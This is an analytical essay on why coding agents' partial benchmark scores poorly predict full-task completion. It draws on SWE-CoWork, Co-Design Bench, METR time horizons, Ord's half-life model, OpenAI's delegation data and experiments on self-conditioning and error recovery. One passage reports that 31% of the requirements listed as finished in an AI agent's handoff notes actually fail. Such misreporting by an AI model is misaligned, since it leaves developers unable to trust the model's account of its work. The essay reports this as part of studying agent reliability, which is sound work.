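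The unchanged number of finished assignments is harder to explain with the product rule. GPT-6 Astra's original scores fit the rule if an assignment has about 5.5 independent parts, because 0.629^5.5 is about 8%. If success on each part rose to 79%, the model should finish about 27% of the assignments, but it still finished only eight of 101. The rule predicts too few failures here, whereas it predicted too many on APIFlow-Bench and RoadmapBench.

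Most assignments probably had several things wrong with them. If an agent misses five requirements, three because it never learned of them and two because its code is faulty, giving it the full list of requirements can fix the first three, but the assignment will still fail. Damage to existing features also prevents completion, and a better list of new requirements does little to prevent that damage.

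Communication can still affect completion. If an agent wrote perfect code but had an independent 64% chance of getting what it needed from each of six colleagues, it would collect everything only about 7% of the time (0.64^6). Its completion rate would be as low as GPT-6 Astra's, but for a different reason. When an agent is weak at both finding requirements and implementing them, fixing only one weakness may not help it finish. A better test of communication would use an agent that finishes most assignments when given the full list of requirements, so that any drop without the list would be visible.

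The full list also saves the agent from searching through outdated documents and leaves more of the eight hours for programming, so the 16 points include what the agent loses to that extra work as well as to poor questioning. With only eight finished assignments to begin with, chance could easily hide a real improvement of a few points, but it is unlikely to hide one as large as the product rule predicts.

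Real colleagues might make the task easier or harder than simulated ones. A colleague who has promised an answer after lunch may send it without a reminder, or forget. Cornelißen points out that the researchers did not examine whether people would respond differently from GPT-5.6 Terra.

Some separate evidence suggests that better communication alone is not enough. *CooperBench* (2026), which studied coding agents working together, found many vague, badly timed and inaccurate messages. But even when the agents communicated effectively, they sometimes didn't do what they had agreed.

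### Co-Design Bench: 273 requests and 2,331 criteria

A benchmark from researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities has a similar gap between partial and full scores. According to Menow's *Créer une application avec l'IA*, it is called Co-Design Bench and the researchers posted it on 26 October 2026. The agent receives a fixed request to change an existing application and has no colleagues to question.

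The researchers started with 37,463 distinct requests from 26,314 real programming sessions with coding agents, according to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026). They looked for signs that the user was having trouble, such as rewording a request several times or undoing the agent's changes by hand. Experts chose 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria, about 8.5 per task. An automatic evaluator grades each attempt by operating the changed application in a browser and inspecting the code. A second evaluator then challenges the favourable verdicts to catch features that look right but don't work.

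The table compares five of the ten models with what the product rule would predict for a task with 8.5 independent criteria.

| Model | Criteria met | Predicted tasks finished | Actual tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 4.7% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 2.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.3% | 2.6% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 0.3% | 6.6% |

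GPT-6 Astra finished more than five times as many tasks as the rule predicts, and Grok 4.6 finished about twenty times as many. Using an average number of criteria could explain part of the difference. If half the tasks had four criteria and half had thirteen, the rule would predict about 12% for GPT-6 Astra instead of 4.7%, because the tasks with four criteria would be much easier to finish. That is still less than half its actual completion rate.

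The rest must come from clustering, which means that criteria in the same task tend to succeed or fail together. One cause is that some tasks are harder than others. GPT-6 Astra finished 41% of the local edits, whose instructions could include images, recordings or documents, but only 17.9% of the tasks that required coordinated changes across a whole codebase. All ten models did worse when a request combined three or four categories of change than when it involved one or two. Criteria can also fail together because they depend on the same code. For instance, if an agent never connects a form to the database, saving, reopening and editing a record will all fail.

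Because of this clustering, the unfinished tasks are further from complete than the 69.9% average suggests. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 26.4% of tasks, so it must have met an average of about 59% in the others. At 8.5 criteria per task, that leaves three or four unmet. Some of the unfinished tasks may need only one small fix, but most of them could be that close only if the rest went very badly.

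Menow cautions against reading these rates as failure rates for all uses of AI, because the researchers deliberately favoured difficult requests that had already caused trouble.

An agent's partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks it finishes. When given the full list of requirements, GPT-6 Astra passed nearly 79% of SWE-CoWork's fail-to-pass tests but finished only 8% of the assignments. On Co-Design Bench, it met a smaller share of the criteria but finished more than three times the share of tasks.

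### How much is unfinished work worth?

An agent that meets nine of ten requirements gets no credit under all-or-nothing grading. This is sometimes justified because one missing part can make the rest unusable. Menow gives the example of a value that changes in a table but not in the total calculated from it. A company can't send invoices with wrong totals, however well the program handles dates and addresses.

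Unfinished work is also less useful when nobody knows which parts are unfinished. If an agent delivered seven of ten requirements and correctly named the missing three, a developer could get on with those. But 31% of the requirements listed as finished in Claude Opus 5.5's handoff notes actually fail, so somebody has to check every one.

But strict grading can miss real progress. GPT-6 Astra's test pass rate improved by 16 points, while its completion rate did not change. A developer taking over the code would probably notice the difference, since there would be far fewer failures to fix.

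The score also depends on how the benchmark divides up the work. An agent that meets eight of ten requirements scores zero if they form a single assignment, but 80% if each is a separate ticket. With smaller units, all-or-nothing grading can produce very high scores instead of single-digit ones. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the data company Snowflake reports results on 65 changes that its own engineers had made to its code, set up and graded as in SWE-bench. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 in at least one of three attempts, though allowing three attempts is generous and Snowflake was partly testing its own product.

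Large assignments are also more vulnerable to mistakes in the tests. If 2% of requirements had a test that rejected correct code, an assignment with 30 requirements would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one such test. A correct solution to that assignment would be marked incomplete, though its partial score would barely change. OpenAI's audits found unfair tests in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so the concern is realistic for any benchmark with many tests per task. Faulty tests might also help explain why the full list of requirements didn't raise completion on SWE-CoWork.

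Lu and colleagues' FrontierCode benchmark also grades things that tests don't cover: style, the quality of the agent's own tests, and whether the agent kept to the change that the maintainer requested. Its use of blockers is a compromise on strictness, because lesser faults lose the agent only part of the score. This is probably closer to how a project would treat the work, but someone who knows the project well has to decide which faults matter.

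The full-task success rate is the right measure for software that will be used without further checks, provided the tests are fair. When a developer will review and finish the work, it would be more useful to know how long that takes compared with doing the whole job by hand. The share of tests passed is only a rough substitute for that comparison, because ten failing tests might come from one forgotten setting that takes a minute to fix, or from a design that the developer has to throw away.

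## METR's time horizons: success rates by length of task

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In March 2025, the best public models completed half of the tasks that take a person about an hour. By November 2026, they completed about half of those that take up to 27 hours.

The product rule can be applied to minutes of human working time, which don't depend on how an agent divides up its work. If every minute carried the same risk of failure, the success rate would halve each time the task grew by a fixed number of minutes, as in radioactive decay. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents behave roughly like this. Other figures from METR and OpenAI show success falling more slowly as tasks get longer, though the choice of tasks may explain some of the difference.

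### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues tested models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the answer.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours.

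The model then attempts each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve that relates the success rate to the length of the task. In its usual form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β),

where t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, for example, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

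The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write code in one go. The people METR times start with little background on the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work would take a professional in their own job.

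### From fifty minutes to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. They found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Later estimates were higher but less certain. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January and retested 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance. The collection now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

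When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate its time horizon precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

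After METR added harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

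The test conditions may also make the agents look more capable than they are. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks are contrived and that the people it timed were a small, unrepresentative group. Few of those tasks penalize mistakes or limit resources, and none involves working with other agents. METR itself lists these differences from ordinary work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. These criticisms mostly concern what a 27-hour horizon means for ordinary work. They don't settle how fast the success rate falls as METR's own tasks get longer, which Ord tried to explain.

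### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, borrows from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Ord assumes that the hazard rate, here the chance h of failing in the next minute of human working time, stays constant. The chance of completing a task of t minutes is then (1 − h)^t, which is the product rule with minutes as its steps. If T is the length at which this chance is one half, the formula becomes

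S(t) = 0.5^(t/T).

T is both the 50% horizon and the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks can't complete two-day tasks as often by working one day at a time. It has to get both days' work right, and the chance of that is only 25%.

The length that an agent completes with some other probability p follows in the same way as for the product rule:

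t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

For 80% this gives 0.223/0.693, or 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For 99% it gives 0.01005/0.693, or 0.0145.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 50% horizon of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes |

Only the 27-hour figure comes from METR's tests, and the other lengths are predictions from Ord's model. METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate a lot.

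Under the model, the 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of just over six doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time about 22 months after they first complete half of them. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, this would take three and a half years.

Ord had some evidence for a constant hazard rate. METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given the 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is well within the margin of error. Ord also fitted exponential curves to the results of six agents and found that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. He left a formal statistical comparison for further work.

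The 50% and 80% horizons had also doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. Halving the hazard rate across tasks of every length would produce this match, but as Ord points out, that is true whether or not the hazard rate is constant, so the match is little evidence of the curve's shape.

If the model is right, a long task is probably a chain of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and agents seldom recover from their mistakes. Ord presents this as suggestive and doesn't claim that the failure rate is exactly constant. He also says nobody knows whether the model holds for other collections of tasks.

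### Signs that the hazard rate falls

METR's curve has a falling hazard rate when β is 1, the value that best matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons. The success rate is then T/(T + t), and the hazard rate is 1/(T + t). For a model with a two-hour horizon, the hazard rate falls from about 0.8% per minute at the start to about 0.4% at the two-hour mark.

METR's curve and Ord's are hard to tell apart within the range that METR can measure well. For tasks a quarter as long as the horizon, Ord's formula gives a success rate of 84% and METR's gives 80%. For tasks four times as long as the horizon, they give 6% and 20%, but METR has had the fewest tasks at those lengths.

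The results for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, fit a constant hazard rate much less well. METR first estimated its time horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With that 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

The Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, allows the hazard rate to change. It adds a second number, k, to Ord's formula:

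S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons give a k of about 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.5's give about 0.48.

The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. Claude Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about four minutes with a constant hazard rate, but between two and three seconds with a falling one (k = 0.48). Neither figure is reliable enough to plan around. Still, for a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate means more failures on short tasks, which is worse for someone who needs 99% reliability, although it also means more successes on very long tasks.

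Chance could account for some of the wide gap between Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR also fits a single curve to tasks of every length, so a few unexpected failures on short tasks can flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

Repeated runs provide stronger evidence against Ord's picture. METR, which then put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, looked at how the model did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all succeed only 1 time in 64, and all fail just as rarely. Much of GPT-5's 50% success rate therefore reflects which tasks it could do, rather than chance on each attempt.

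This changes the answer to Ord's question about Monday and Tuesday. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of projects, always fails on another third, and has an even chance of success each day on the rest. It gets Monday's work right half the time. If Tuesday's work belongs to the same project, it gets both days right about 42% of the time, rather than the 25% the product rule gives. The same mixture effect makes the product rule fail for a benchmark's average.

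Ord considers a similar explanation for people. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. With a half-life of an hour and a half, their success rate at twelve hours would be only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours, so people depart from the model even more than he says.) People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or the average may combine experts with less able people. Ord leaves both possibilities open, and he treats any departure from a constant failure rate as a clue to what agents do wrong or right. The GPT-5 result suggests that mixtures matter for agents too.

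### Half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks

METR's tasks are designed for testing, but OpenAI has published success rates for work its own researchers give to coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in October agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours.

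The second range is twice as long as the first, so if the hazard rate is constant, its success rate should be the square of the first range's rate. The last column below shows the squares of 46% and 23%.

| Month in 2026 | Two to four hours | Four to eight hours | Constant hazard rate predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October | 46% | 35% | 21% |

Ord's model underestimates success on the longer tasks in both months. The spread of task lengths within each range makes little difference. If October's tasks were spread evenly, the prediction would rise only to about 22%. A constant failure rate would produce the drop from 46% to 35% only if the longer tasks took just about 1.35 times as long as the shorter ones on average. Averages of about 3.5 hours in the first range and 4.7 in the second would fit, which is possible but a little contrived.

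A Weibull curve with a k of about 0.45 fits both months, since it turns 23% into 13% and 46% into 35%. This k is close to the 0.48 from Claude Opus 4.5's horizons on METR's tasks, but the match could be a coincidence because each value comes from just two success rates.

The overall success rates are also far below what METR's 27 hours would suggest. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours should complete a three-hour task 93% of the time, and OpenAI's agents managed about half that. METR times people who are new to a project, which could account for much of the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. At that extreme, a task that takes METR's newcomers 27 hours would take an insider 2.7 hours, which is about the length at which OpenAI's success rate falls below half.

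But insiders' greater speed can't explain why OpenAI's agents fail so often on short tasks. Naam calculates that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. A constant hazard rate with a half-life of 2.7 hours would put the 80% horizon at 52 minutes. Naam's figure for Google is nine minutes. He compares his figures with the four hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview and concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Part of the gap comes from who does the timing, and part from a flatter curve of success rate against task length.

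### How the choice of tasks can flatten the curve

METR chooses the tasks its agents attempt, but at OpenAI the researchers choose, and they have good reason to learn what agents are bad at. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to greater ability. Researchers' choices can also distort a comparison between short and long tasks in a single month.

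Success varies greatly with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also gives rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Watching a training run may take a person hours but require few decisions, so an hour of it probably gives an agent fewer chances to fail than an hour of programming.

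Suppose researchers delegate monitoring and difficult programming to agents, which complete 80% of three-hour monitoring tasks and 25% of three-hour programming tasks. Both kinds of task have a constant hazard rate, so at six hours the success rates fall to 64% and 6%. If monitoring makes up 38% of the three-hour tasks, agents complete 46% of them overall. With the same mix, they would complete 28% of the six-hour tasks, more than the 21% that Ord's formula predicts from the average. If researchers are more careful with long assignments and make half of them monitoring, agents complete 35%. These invented numbers reproduce OpenAI's October results exactly, even though every task in the example fits Ord's model.

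Some requests fail whatever their length, because they are ambiguous, they are impossible, or a tool is broken. If 40% of requests were like this, and the rest had a constant hazard rate and a 76% success rate in the shorter range, agents would complete 46% of the shorter tasks (0.6 × 0.76) and 35% of the longer ones (0.6 × 0.76²). This fits the two success rates as well as the previous example does, without assuming any difference in what researchers delegate, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from those rates alone.

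OpenAI's method of judging success could also affect the results. For its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the tasks and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method in November. If the newer figures still leave out uncertain cases, and long failures are often hard to identify, the success rate for the longer range will be too high. For example, if 21 of 100 long tasks succeeded and 40 of the 79 failures had no clear verdict, the recorded success rate would be 21 out of 60, or 35%, rather than 21%.

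Errors in the estimated task lengths would have a similar effect. If one in five tasks in each range belonged in the other, a constant hazard rate would produce success rates of 46% in the shorter range and 31% in the longer one, because the longer range would include some short, easy tasks and the shorter range some long, hard ones.

Human help probably works in the opposite direction. The September report found that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. Longer tasks give researchers more opportunities to intervene, and a task with any intervention can't count as a success without help. Agents might have completed some of those tasks anyway, so the rate of success without help could fall faster with task length than it would from the agents' abilities alone.

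### A decline with length, but how steep?

*Beyond pass@1*, a March 2026 study of 23,392 attempts, also reports that agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, where success fell from 46% to 35%. A constant hazard rate, a falling hazard rate and a mixture of tasks would all produce a decline, so telling them apart requires measuring how much success falls when a task doubles in length and nothing else about it changes.

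Comparing a set of short tasks with a different set of long ones can't directly measure the effect of task length, because the long tasks may be of another kind, and people may have picked them because agents can do them. A hazard rate calculated this way also doesn't describe what happens within a run. Error rates could rise during a run, as some experiments have found, while the calculated hazard rate falls because the longest tasks contain more routine work per hour.

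METR's definition of a task makes it hard to change length alone. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Making such a task longer usually changes what the work involves and how hard each hour is. To lengthen the work while keeping every step equally hard, an experiment needs a much simpler task than the ones programmers are paid to do.

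## An experiment on long execution: does the error rate per step stay constant?

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published an experiment in which language models did the simple task of keeping a running total, adding one number after another for a hundred turns or more. The error rate rose as the runs went on, even though each addition was about as hard as the last. Part of the increase came from the growing length of the conversation, and part from the models' own earlier mistakes, which made further mistakes more likely.

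Long tasks usually have several sources of failure. An agent that books a flight has to decide what to check, know how to check it, and carry out the checks without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues call these planning, knowledge and execution. They suspected that models failed long puzzles because they made mistakes in carrying out the right plan, although other researchers had taken these failures as evidence that models can't reason. They therefore designed a task that supplies the plan and the knowledge, so the model only has to execute.

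### Three turns of the task

The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn lists one or more of the words. The model looks up their values, adds them to the total so far and answers with the new total. A step is one look-up and one addition.

The table shows three turns with one word each. The words and values come from the paper, and the model's answers are invented.

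| Turn | Word and value | Correct total | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt, −64 | −7 | 3 |

The model makes a mistake on turn 2, then correctly subtracts 64 from its wrong total on turn 3. Turn 3 counts as correct for turn accuracy, which measures only the change from the previous answer. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far, so this run stops counting as a success at turn 2.

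The same three words could also arrive in a single turn, and the model would then output only the final total. The experimenters can therefore vary the number of turns and the number of steps per turn separately. For example, sixty steps can be sixty turns of one word each or six turns of ten words each.

With the total number of steps fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse when the work was spread over many simple turns. Gemma3-12B did well with either very few or very many words per turn and badly in between. So even on this task, a model's error rate per step depends on how the steps are divided into turns.

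### Nearly perfect at one step, but not at fifteen

Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each turn had one word, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn.

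Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even when their first-turn scores were almost the same. Each model had 100 runs, so a perfect first-turn score could mean 99% accuracy or 99.9%. Under the product rule, a model with 99.9% accuracy would last ten times as long as one with 99%.

The product rule explains only part of the larger models' advantage, because their turn accuracy also fell more slowly during a run.

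Models were almost perfect at looking up a number or adding two numbers when they did only one of these and had no total to maintain. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The decline seems to come from keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Long histories and wrong answers

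Models often do worse when their input is longer, whatever it contains, so length alone could explain the decline. To separate this from the effect of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with answers that had a chosen error rate, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

If every earlier answer is correct and accuracy at turn 100 is still lower than at turn 1, the longer history must be the cause. Replacing some correct answers with wrong ones leaves the length about the same, so any further drop must come from the errors.

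Sinha and colleagues found both effects. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a flawless history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. They call the second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn mostly by predicting which text is likely to come next, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The experiment establishes the effect but doesn't test this explanation.

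Larger models solved only one of the two problems. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained mistakes.

Self-conditioning raises the average error rate but doesn't change the chance of finishing without a mistake, because a model's own mistakes can't affect it before it has made one. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 1% of turns until its first mistake and on 5% of turns afterwards. By turn 100, about 63% of runs contain a mistake, so the average error rate across runs has risen from 1% to 3.5%. The other 37% finish all 100 turns without a mistake, the same share the product rule predicts for a constant error rate of 1%.

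So when a single mistake means failure, only the effect of length makes the product rule overestimate the chance of success, and that effect was small for the largest models over 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters more when a task can still succeed after a mistake, as is true of most programming.

### Reasoning before each answer

Qwen3 models can also be set to write out their reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning when the models did this. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

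The researchers suggest two reasons. These models have had reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The set-up also deletes the reasoning after each turn, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary Gemma3 models still did worse after a history of mistakes when asked to think step by step, although the researchers had to write the earlier reasoning themselves for this test.

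Two other remedies helped only briefly or slightly. Instructing models to recheck the total on every turn improved Gemma3 models at first, but they filled their context sooner and then their performance collapsed. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only a little.

Showing the model only the most recent turns worked much better. This removes old mistakes but also shortens the history, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. This approach is practical only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, whereas a programmer who could remember only the last few minutes would do much worse.

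Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. The table shows the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Date of the developer's report | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 120 |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could complete at most six steps. If the product rule holds within a turn, GPT-5 made about one mistake every 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one every 540.

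Sinha and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2026. By then there was evidence that reasoning does not always protect a model from mistakes in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of difficult competition mathematics problems.

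| Model | Problem alone | With one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |

The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small, and with only 60 problems they could be due to chance. Qwen3-32B's drop is larger, and the model belongs to the family that had shown no self-conditioning when it reasoned about running totals. In another test on open models, accuracy usually fell even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. On a number puzzle, the models' new answers were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than the answers they produced without seeing it.

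The two experiments probably got different results because the earlier mistakes relate differently to the next answer. An old wrong total gives no clue to the value of the next word, which a reasoning model can work out afresh. A wrong solution to the same problem suggests an approach, and the model may follow it and repeat the error. Debugging is more like the second case, since the agent's failed fixes remain in its context while it looks for a better one. But Cheng and colleagues took the wrong solutions from a few selected models, so most of the models they tested were reading other models' mistakes.

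### Failed fixes and test results

Programming differs from the running-total task because the code exists outside the conversation, and running it can reveal mistakes that the agent can then repair. In the running-total task, the model gets no feedback when an answer is wrong.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks by searching for cases where an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like it occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). An agent can also repeat mistakes because it misunderstood the task from the start, so these figures are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

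Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, tested how seeing a failed attempt at a real software repair affects a model's next attempt. They ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When an attempt failed the benchmark's tests, they restored the original code and let the model try again. Some second attempts started afresh, while others had the failed change and the test output in the prompt. The table shows how often the second attempt succeeded for the original model and for two versions with extra training.

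| Extra training | Fresh attempt | With the failed change and test output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement learning that includes retries after failure | 17.0% | 19.0% |

Without practice at retrying, the model did better starting fresh than when it saw its first attempt, even though the test output showed what had gone wrong. The model made use of this information after practice, and the useful part was the test output. When the practiced model saw only its failed change, it succeeded 15.7% of the time, less often than when it started fresh.

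Each of these gaps is only one to three percentage points, on roughly 900 to 1,100 failed first attempts, so any one of them could be due to chance. Findings from a model with 4 billion parameters may also not apply to the best coding agents. The model also received results from the benchmark's tests, which an agent would not normally have in real work. Still, the experiment's results suggest that a model can learn to use its mistakes instead of repeating them.

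Restoring the code also removed any damage from the first attempt. An agent midway through a task has no such reset, so deleting a mistake from its history leaves the mistake in the code. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using an exercise in which agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They measured how many of the next few squares that needed correcting or filling the models got right.

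With the original history, the models got 50% of these squares right. When the researchers changed the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, without correcting the grid itself, accuracy fell to 44%. Adding a note that described the mistake and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. Most of that gain came from giving the models the answer. In a separate test, pointing out the wrong value without giving the right one had no clear effect.

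In the running-total experiment, correcting the history could only help, because the task had no state outside the history. For a coding agent, a history that omits a defect still in the code may be worse than one that includes it. Pakhomov and colleagues note that the evidence for self-conditioning still came from artificial histories with no such external state. Their own experiment did not involve programming, and its models continued runs that other models had begun.

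### Mistakes that agents repair

Many mistakes don't end a run. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few turns. They also seemed to get better at repairing a type of error after repairing one like it. This would be the opposite of self-conditioning, but the pattern could also arise because some agents are better at repairs throughout, or because some tasks are easier.

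Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found something similar in 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, using seven models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and, before recovery became impossible, in 37% of the failed ones.

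Real tasks also require planning, which the running-total task was designed to remove. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) reports on more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The success rate fell slowly at first and then sharply. Under the product rule, it would fall by the most percentage points over the first few added steps, so this pattern suggests that errors at each step became more likely as the tasks grew.

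This doesn't necessarily mean that the models got worse at the same work, as they did with running totals. Joining tasks also gives the models more to plan and remember, and errors in planning and memory accounted for many of the failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues use a separate category for mistakes that build on earlier ones, such as treating a failed command as if it had worked. A language model assigned the causes of failure, and the researchers compared its judgments with a person's on only 40 runs. None of the tasks required changes to a large software project.

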